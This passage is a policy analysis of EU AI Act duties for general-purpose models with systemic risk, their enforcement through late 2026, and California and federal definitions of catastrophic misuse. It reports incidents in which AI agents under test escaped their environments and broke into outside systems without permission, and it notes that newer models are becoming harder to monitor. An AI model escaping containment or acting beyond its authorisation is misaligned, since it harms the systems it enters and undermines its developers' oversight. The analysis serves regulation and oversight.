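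These documents do not show that weapons or cyberattacks were the main motive for the model rules. Recital 110 of the final Act does mention both dangers, giving lower barriers to weapons development and offensive cyber capabilities as examples of systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from December 2024, illustrated systemic risk with chemical and biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation. A later version, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, kept only weapons and loss of control.

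### Which models the duties cover

The systemic-risk duties apply only to general-purpose models. Article 3(63) defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can form part of many different products. The definition applies whether the provider sells access online or lets people download the model. It excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Commission's working test for generality, which uses training compute and the type of output, matters most for specialised models.

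The model must also present systemic risk, usually because it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact as presenting systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII for this decision include test results, the number of users and access to tools, according to the European Commission.

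Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Doubling the text would raise the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold. The Council presidency's draft set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, but it also included a second threshold for models available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, regardless of training compute.

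The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an imperfect but convenient proxy for capability, because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can easily estimate. Compute does not specifically measure a model's abilities in biology or hacking. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, and they may learn this before training starts. The Commission can therefore know about a model before anyone has tested it with questions about pathogens. Under Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces online, the threshold is an initial figure for the Commission to adjust and to supplement with tests of capability.

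A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model presents no systemic risk. It must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers its argument. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason for an exemption. If a model could help someone make a weapon, the provider can use a filter to meet its duty to reduce that risk, but even an excellent filter does not remove the duty. Under Annex III, by contrast, a provider can avoid the high-risk class by excluding the listed uses in its documents.

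High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, so a model could fall outside the definition and still be dangerous. The European Commission expects the required level to change as models improve. Suppose a model released in 2026 can guide novices through the laboratory step where most of them fail. A new model with the same ability in 2028 would help them just as much, but its provider could argue that it was not among the most advanced. The Commission could still designate the model if it showed that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models, but it would probably have to rely on impact.

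### What Article 55 requires

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an online copy of the provision, lists four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks in the EU that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
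- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The second duty requires providers to mitigate risks as well as assess them, so it avoids the uncertainty over whether Article 9 makes providers of high-risk systems prevent misuse or only evaluate it. Article 55 also refers to risks from "use" without limiting this to intended use, so a provider cannot escape the duty by forbidding weapons work in its terms of service. The fourth duty also helps against misuse by guarding against theft, since a thief who copied the model could run it without the provider's filters or account checks.

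The model rules apply, in the European Commission's words, "regardless of what is or will be its ultimate use". The model's provider would have to deal with questions about pathogens both for an assistant sold to screen job applicants, which is a listed use, and for one sold with every listed use excluded. A hotel that built its booking assistant on the model would ordinarily have no systemic-risk duties. The hypothetical list entry for systems "capable of answering questions on pathogens" would have burdened the hotel as much as the model's provider.

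### Can one attacker create a systemic risk?

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) is harder to apply to a lone attacker. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer, through companies that build products on it, to their users.

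On a narrow reading, this describes a fault that passes from the model into thousands of products, such as a bias that makes many companies reject the same job applicants. If one person started an epidemic with help from one AI assistant, a provider could argue that nothing had propagated across the value chain, because the disease spread from person to person.

But the definition concerns a risk, and the risk does spread along the chain even if only one user ever causes harm. Every product built on the model may carry its dangerous ability, and the more people use those products, the likelier it is that one of them wants to attack someone. Let *N* be the number of users and *m* the share who would attempt an attack, with *p*₀ and *p*₁ again as their chances of success without and with the model. If the model does not change how many people try, the expected number of additional successful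 attacks is

*N* × *m* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

A model's reach affects how many attacks it is likely to cause, even though each attack needs only one attacker. In an example with invented figures, one user in 10 million is a would-be attacker, and the model raises each attacker's chance of carrying out an attack by three percentage points. With 100 million users, the model would cause 0.3 additional attacks on average. With one million, it would cause 0.003.

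Recital 110 supports this broader reading, because its examples would make little sense if help to a single attacker could never count as a systemic risk. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) repeats the requirement that the impact can spread along the value chain, but lists "asymmetric impact" among the features that contribute to systemic risk, meaning that a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm. A recital cannot create a duty and the Code cannot change the Act, so the EU's Court of Justice could still choose the narrow reading. That seems unlikely, since it would exclude one of the dangers the legislators named.

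The other parts of the definition impose more practical limits. If an answer is in any library and much weaker models also give it, the risk is hardly specific to high-impact capabilities. An intrusion at one small clinic, however serious for its patients, may affect the EU market too little to qualify. A model that let thousands of attackers repeat that intrusion elsewhere would much more clearly pose a systemic risk.

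### The Code's four risks

Article 55 does not explain how to test for any particular danger, so providers can rely on the Code of Practice until the EU has a suitable technical standard. Independent experts whom the Commission had appointed led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under this chapter, signatories must always assess four risks, in addition to any others they identify:

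- **CBRN:** helping people carry out attacks, or cause accidents, with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials;
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model;
- **Cyber offence:** making large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks possible, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

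Samwald and colleagues' entries for CBRN and cyber offence both cover significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. This resembles the distinction between Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for help to people with basic training, and its CB-2 threshold, for help to well-funded teams seeking new weapons. A provider that tested only how much its model helps novices would therefore miss part of the risk. The CBRN entry also covers the stages from design to use, including acquiring materials, which Hong and colleagues left out of their laboratory trial.

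The chapter sets out a cycle that signatories must complete at least once before they place a model on the market:

1. They identify the risks and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
2. They analyse each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model and estimating the probability and severity of harm.
3. They compare the results with criteria they have already set and decide whether the risks are acceptable.
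4. If the risks are not acceptable, they add safeguards or restrict the release, then begin again at the first step.

Providers may comply without following the Code, but they have to show the European Commission that their alternative is adequate. The Commission says the Code gives signatories no presumption of conformity, which would mean that regulators assumed they complied with the Act. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could therefore find that a signatory had followed the Code and still broken Article 55. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in 2025 that the Code did offer a presumption of conformity.

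### One model through the cycle

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text. It estimates the compute at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and notifies the Commission before training begins. Within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before release, the company must approve a safety framework that sets out how it will assess and reduce the risks of its models. For each of the four risks, the framework must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also describe the safeguards required at each tier.

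For CBRN, the company might set one tier for models that double a novice's chance of completing an important laboratory task, and a higher tier for models that can replace a scarce specialist. During training, it runs quick automated tests at preset points. Before release, its testers use a version with as few safeguards as possible and try at least as hard as a real attacker would to get help from it. Otherwise, a refusal could hide an ability that someone might later unlock.

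In an invented trial with a harmless virus, 12 of 100 novices succeed with the model and 8 of 100 with only the internet. Success is 1.5 times as likely with the model, which is below the first tier. But the approximate 95% interval for this factor is 0.6 to 3.5, so the true value could easily be more than two. Samwald and colleagues require a safety margin for such uncertainty but don't say how large it should be. A cautious company would treat the tier as reached, while another might rely on the estimate of 1.5 and release the model with fewer safeguards. The Code's recitals favour caution where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment.

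The cautious company adds filters and limits detailed virology answers to scientists it has vetted. It then has to test whether people can get round these safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The Code encourages methods that reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but this too is only in a recital. A company that refused most virologists would not clearly break any of the Code's commitments.

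For cyber offence, the company writes a scenario in which criminals use the model to break into many small firms at once. It sets a tier at the ability to take over a weakly defended company network without human help, and the model does this in four of ten attempts on a simulated network. The estimate is again uncertain, but the ability is clear because testers have watched the model use it. It would be weak to argue that a small network is not a "large-scale" target, because the Code counts attack scaling as part of the risk, and someone can run many copies of a model at once. The company therefore gives the full capability only to approved security firms and gives everyone else a version with filters.

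Independent evaluators must normally test the model for both dangers too. The company can skip this if it searched early and found nobody qualified, or if the model is no more dangerous than a suitable reference model. A model already on the market before the Code's publication can serve as the reference, even if nobody assessed it under the Code, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Given Hong and colleagues' results with mid-2025 models, this baseline is fairly reassuring about novices working with viruses, but they did not test experts or cyberattacks.

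By the time it releases a model, the company normally has to give the Commission's AI Office a report on it. The report must justify the decision to release the model, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company then monitors the model in use. If it learns that the model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, it has two days to send an initial report. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

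These later steps will probably be more useful for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. After an intrusion, the company can close accounts, improve its filters and warn other possible targets. A report sent ten days after the first death in an epidemic might help investigators find the source, but it would not stop the disease from spreading. Protection against weapons therefore depends almost entirely on the tests and safeguards before release. This is even more true of a model that anyone can download, since the provider cannot take back the copies. The European Commission notes that providers of such models may need to reduce the risks before release.

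### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

In the invented trial, both companies could follow the same steps and make different decisions about the same result. CSET observes that providers set their own acceptable level of risk, which may be higher than other people would tolerate. The company earns the revenue from a release, while the public bears much of the danger. CSET also warns that commercial interests can easily interfere with caution when companies have no defined thresholds and decide at the time of release.

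CSET's partial answer is that a signatory must fix its criteria in advance, so it cannot quietly relax them when a profitable model fails a test. This constraint is limited because the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald et al.) allows signatories to update their frameworks if they explain each change and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. A company could still move a tier before its next release if the AI Office accepted its argument for doing so.

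The Code's recitals suggest a reason for leaving so much to providers. They call finding the best safety methods "an evolving challenge" and say risk management should keep up with new capabilities and be proportionate to the danger. A provider knows its own model best and can adopt a better test as soon as one exists, whereas a test fixed in the Code might soon be obsolete.

This is a good reason to let companies choose their tests, but a weaker reason to let them choose how much danger the public should accept. If one provider accepted a one-in-10,000 annual chance of contributing to a catastrophic attack and another accepted one in 1,000, knowing more about their models would not show which was right. Regulators could set a common limit and leave the methods to the companies. But nobody can yet measure such small probabilities, so a numerical limit might only encourage companies to produce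 convenient estimates. The Code lets them describe a risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", which avoids implying more precision than the evidence supports but makes companies harder to compare.

For now, the main check is the AI Office, which sees the full frameworks and model reports and can question a lenient tier. The public sees much less, because signatories have to publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticises this because it leaves outsiders little to examine. For example, a biologist who wanted to check whether a company had set its CBRN tier too high might not be able to find out what the tier was.

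## What has enforcement of the EU duties shown so far?

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent companies two rounds of questions about safety, but it does not appear to have opened formal proceedings, ordered changes to a model or fined anyone. The best-known incidents behind those questions were break-ins by AI agents, so they show little about how well the duties protect people against weapons.

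### What the Commission can do

Until August, providers could choose whether to cooperate. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in June that providers would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these duties, can go from asking questions to restricting a model.

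| Power | What it allows | Publicly reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting information | Demanding documents and answers that show whether a provider meets its duties | Requests to more than 30 companies in August, further questions to two in November |
| Evaluating a model | Testing the model itself, if necessary with independent experts | None |
| Ordering corrective measures | Making a provider correct a breach or reduce a risk | None |
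| Restricting market access | Limiting a model's availability in the EU | None |
| Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with almost no revenue up to €15 million. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing a request, wherever the company has its headquarters.

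Detailed rules for evaluations and fines followed on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the rules cover how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission selects independent experts. They also let a company respond in writing to preliminary findings before the Commission decides on a fine.

The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 staff. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), a Commission official gives slightly different figures of 38 people on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, out of 145 in the whole office. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

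A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the office on systemic risks and testing methods. The European Commission announced their appointment on 1 June in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve for two years in a personal capacity, and most work at universities. They can also vote by simple majority to send the Commission an alert about a particular model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert lets the Commission request information, evaluate the model or ask for measures.

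### The first test

In mid-July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations without permission during tests. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported on 1 September that the Commission had since requested information from more than 30 AI companies.

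The AI Office probably sent these requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* is consistent with it, reporting on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Mondaq, however, dates the requests to 29 August.

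About ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about twenty received questions about copyright and training data. Virkkunen gave these numbers to a Polish broadcaster, in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, and confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. The safety questions covered three subjects:

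- how companies secure their models, including whether they run them in environments that the models cannot break out of;
- how they use outside experts to evaluate models;
- how they monitor models after release.

The legal basis for the request was Article 91, which lets the Commission demand whatever it needs to check compliance with the duties for general-purpose models, including the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information", but that it was less simple than the title suggests. According to Mondaq, ignoring such a request or giving a misleading answer can lead to the full fine of 3% or €15 million.

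OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

On 6 November the AI Office sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic alone. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, what kind had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, notes that the Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. By then every company had answered the August requests, and the AI Office was analysing their replies.

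The Commission seems to have asked the two companies questions rather than opened formal proceedings, although Euronews described it as investigating them. In November, Virkkunen still spoke of an investigation as a possible next step. "The first actions are always requests for information", she said in an interview for ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

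### Does the Act apply during a test?

The companies may have a legal defence, because the models were being tested when they escaped. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example.

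The Commission's reading has some support in Article 55, which covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes research models and prototypes not yet on the market, and a model does not enter the market by breaking out of a test. The exemption would be much weaker for a model already on the market. Stan reported that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU, it would have difficulty arguing that the model was a prototype just because some copies were being tested.

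A court's answer would also matter for weapons, because thieves could steal a dangerous model before its release. If the lawyers are right, the provider might have had no duty under the Act to protect it.

### Calls for faster action

In a July letter, researchers and civil-society organisations had asked the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued nobody would take the rules seriously unless the Commission imposed penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

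The AI Office sent its November questions after three of those months had passed. That is slow by Touzet's standard, but four months is a short time to question a company, test its model and hear its defence. The Commission also faces pressure to enforce less strictly. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different digital law, US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned it of serious consequences.

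In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to the EU's heads of government, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

### A threshold from 2023

Negotiators chose the training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, when few models came near it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

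If 30 models were above the threshold, a unit of 36 people would have little more than one person to check each model for risks from weapons, cyberattacks and other sources. Touzet proposes concentrating on the few providers with the most capable models. The AI Office seems to have done this in August, when it sent safety questions to only about ten companies. Under this approach, the threshold works as a first filter, and providers of less advanced models can apply for an exemption.

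Raising the threshold would reduce the workload, but it could exclude some dangerous models. If reaching a given ability in biology took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, and the compute needed halves each year, it would take 5 × 10²⁴ by 2027, which is below today's threshold. A higher threshold would exclude such models even sooner, and the Commission would have to find and designate them one by one, though the Scientific Panel's alerts could help. Another reason for caution is that companies plan large training runs in advance and want to know which duties will apply.

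### Relying on companies' own accounts

The signatories of the November letter also object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers say about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results.

The agent incidents support this objection. Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The threat of fines may discourage a company from lying, but it cannot make the company report incidents it has not noticed. This problem will get worse if the newest models are harder to monitor.

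The Commission can check what providers report by testing a model itself, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has also opened a complaints tool, a separate channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, and a whistleblower tool. Employees may know about a weak test or an unreported incident that would never appear in a company's documents. But the Commission has not announced any evaluation of its own, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether it can find errors in what a provider reports.

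### A code that companies can refuse

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code of Practice, according to Soares. Meta has not, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter contains all the Code's commitments on weapons and cyberattacks, so xAI's partial signature makes little difference for those risks. The other two chapters deal with transparency and copyright.

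Meta's refusal to sign the Code matters more, although Article 55 still applies to any of its models that present systemic risk. Any disagreement would be over details that only the Code spells out, such as who tests the models. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, but Article 55 does not say who must do the testing. The Code normally requires independent evaluators, but Meta has not signed it and could argue that good internal tests are enough.

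The incidents do not show that signing makes a company safer. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed, and Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta in an address to the Scientific Panel on 9 October, according to Punto Informatico. A practical advantage of signing is that the Commission can compare a company's actions with its promises.

### What the cases reveal about weapons

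In the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the agents acted on their own during tests, and no user had asked for help with an attack. The Code treats such behavior as a possible loss of control as well as a cyber risk. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about whether providers stop people from misusing a released model, even for hacking.

The Commission has since been a target of such misuse itself. Report's *Еврокомиссия подтвердила киберкампанию с использованием ИИ в октябре* (2026) describes a campaign, detected by the Commission on 22 October, in which attackers used a publicly available AI tool to find weaknesses in its systems. The Commission temporarily shut down several applications. It said it had found no sign of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole, but did not say who was responsible. Outsiders cannot judge whether the tool's provider had systemic-risk duties,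 or neglected them, without knowing which tool the attackers used.

There is no comparable public case for chemical or biological weapons. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen said in October that the risks were currently mainly in cybersecurity and that biological weapons were a more serious danger for the future. Touzet had warned against neglecting biological risks just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred. The victim of an intrusion may notice it and complain, but if a model gives someone dangerous help with a pathogen, people outside the company may have nothing to notice until an attack.

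Virkkunen also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Act is less strict, so Anthropic can release models that it treats as having reached CB-1 if its filters reduce the risk enough. The Commission would have to decide whether they do, and it has not published a view.

The AI Office may already know more than the public does. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, and their answers may describe how they test for help with weapons. The office can also evaluate a released model's abilities in biology and try to get past its safeguards without waiting for an incident. Until it does so and publishes at least the main results, the lack of a case involving weapons is weak evidence that providers are complying.

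## How do US laws define catastrophic misuse?

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines catastrophic misuse by the harm that could result and by what the model does to cause it. Expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon counts whether or not a person is directing the model, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack by a hacker who directs the model therefore seems to fall outside the definition. The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements since January 2025.

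### A federal definition based on what a model could enable

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". The order, printed as the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), first described the kind of model it meant, with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of applications. The model also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that seriously endangered security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

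- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control through deception.

The definition did not depend on the purpose for which a developer sold the model. A model that could help with a weapon met the definition even if a filter stopped it from doing so. The European Commission later took the same position on its systemic-risk duties. The wording on easy modification also mattered for models that anyone can download, since users may be able to remove the refusals a developer has trained into them.

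The weapons example involved only non-experts, so it was closer to Anthropic's CB-1 threshold than to CB-2. But it was just an example, so help for trained scientists could also have qualified. The cyber example did not require the model to act alone, so it could cover a model directed by a human hacker.

Such a definition can't be applied to a model that does not exist yet, so the executive order also set a threshold based on training computation. Until officials set technical criteria, developers had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or a lower number for models trained mainly on biological data. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. By then, California had tried to go further by requiring developers to prevent the harm.

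### The dispute over SB 1047

The California legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, test it before release and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

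That term included mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that the model conducted or gave precise instructions for.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it did not account for "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He also opposed applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted a future bill to cover only AI in high-risk settings.

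A rule of that kind would have had the same gap as the EU's list of high-risk uses. Someone at home who asks an assistant about a pathogen is not in a high-risk environment, and the assistant makes no decision about anyone. The complaint about basic functions also overstated the burden on ordinary businesses. A hotel that used a large model to answer guests' questions would have had no duties as a developer unless it spent more than $10 million retraining the model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, published before the veto, warned that some of the opposition might rest on misreadings of the text.

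Newsom's second, better objection was that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. But this is a reason to cover more models, and a rule limited to high-risk environments would also miss a small model that an attacker runs at home. He also wanted legislation to rest on evidence, which was a fair demand in 2024, when researchers had published only a few small experiments on weapons.

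*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, weapons and automated crime as the dangers the bill was meant to address. Wiener argued that the companies themselves acknowledged these risks and that nobody could enforce their voluntary commitments. He said the veto left them free of any binding restrictions from American policymakers. His argument supports having a law but does not settle which models it should cover.

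### What counts as a catastrophe under SB 53

Newsom then appointed a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. They advised legislators to focus on the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. In a passage that Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted, they also found that evidence of weapons risks from novices had grown since their March draft. Newsom signed Wiener's new bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). SB 53 doesn't depend on high-risk environments either.

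The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk by several conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. The developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or release, would materially contribute to the harm.
3. The harm is severe enough: over 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion.
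4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material". Developers might disagree, for example, about whether a one-in-10,000 annual chance of contributing to a million deaths is material or remote.

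The fourth condition matters most for large-scale crime. Suppose a model running on its own steals $60,000 from each of 20,000 small firms. The total loss is $1.2 billion, but if each theft is a separate incident, each falls far below the threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood in July, shows that the earlier wording also covered harm from a single "scheme, or course of conduct", which would easily have included the 20,000 thefts. Legislators removed those words, though the state could still argue that one campaign is one incident.

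### Public information and expert help

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose model). An assistant that repeats a textbook's account of how a pathogen spreads therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the law, even if the person asking wants to start an outbreak. The exclusion follows the same reasoning as the definition of uplift.

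The "substantially similar" test compares information, while uplift depends on what people manage to do. Even if every fact in a long answer were public somewhere, the answer could still help by selecting the relevant facts, putting them in order and correcting the reader's mistakes. A tailored guide like this is probably best read as not "substantially similar" to a hundred scattered articles, though a developer could argue that all of its contents were already public. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), supports this reading by distinguishing a search engine that points to information from a model that combines it and guides the user.

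SB 1047 had a slightly different exclusion, for information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably find. SB 53 doesn't mention an ordinary person, so a paper in a specialist journal that a novice would never find or would not understand may now count as public. SB 53 is stricter about the other source, which cannot be a foundation model, so a developer cannot defend a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's assistant gives it too.

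### A hacker who stays at the keyboard

The condition on cyberattacks is much narrower than the one on weapons. A model meets the weapons condition if it provides expert-level assistance, even if a person plans and carries out the whole attack. For cyberattacks, the model must engage in the conduct itself, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This phrase comes before the words "either a cyberattack or", so it applies to both cyberattacks and the other crimes. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an independent summary of the law, gives the same interpretation.

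By contrast, the July draft's list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about human oversight.

| Text | Help with weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded) | Making CBRN weapons substantially easier for non-experts | Enabling powerful attacks, whether or not a person directs them |
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Causing or materially enabling mass casualties from a CBRN weapon | Conducting attacks on critical infrastructure, or giving precise instructions for them |
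| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Expert-level assistance | Conducting or assisting in an attack |
| SB 53 as enacted (2025) | Expert-level assistance | Conducting an attack without meaningful human oversight |

A hypothetical hacker wants to shut down a group of hospitals. He chooses the hospitals and asks a model to find a flaw in their software and write a program that exploits it. He tests the program, has the model correct it, and launches the attack, which kills sixty patients.

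The deaths exceed the threshold, but the weapons condition is not met because he used no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The cyber condition is not met because he supervised the work throughout. The model did not evade its user's control, since it did as he asked. He talked it past a safeguard, but it would be a stretch to say that the model thereby evaded its developer's control, since he was the one who got around the safeguard. On the most natural reading of California's law, the risk of this attack is therefore not a catastrophic risk.

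The law would cover the attack if the hacker named the hospitals, started the model and left it to run unsupervised, even though his intention and the number of deaths would be the same. It would also cover the case if he instead asked for expert-level help in releasing a pathogen, even if he closely supervised every step.

Many real attacks will fall between the first two versions. Anthropic reported that in the spying campaign that used Claude Code, the model did most of the work but people made a few important decisions. A developer's lawyer would call those decisions meaningful intervention. The state could answer that approving a step without examining it is not meaningful intervention, or that the model carried out some stages entirely alone. SB 53 does not define "cyberattack" or "meaningful". Its requirement that courts interpret it liberally favours the state, but the removal of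 "assist" favours the developer.

According to the September committee analysis, legislators narrowed the bill's definitions, among other changes, to address opponents' concerns. The analysis gives no specific reason for dropping assistance with cyberattacks. One possible reason is that developers feared the rule might treat much everyday coding help as dangerous, although the same concern applies to biology, and the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion already exclude nearly all ordinary requests. The committee also justified the final wording partly by noting that a frontier model can write malware code, even though such help no longer counts by itself.

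### How much the gap matters

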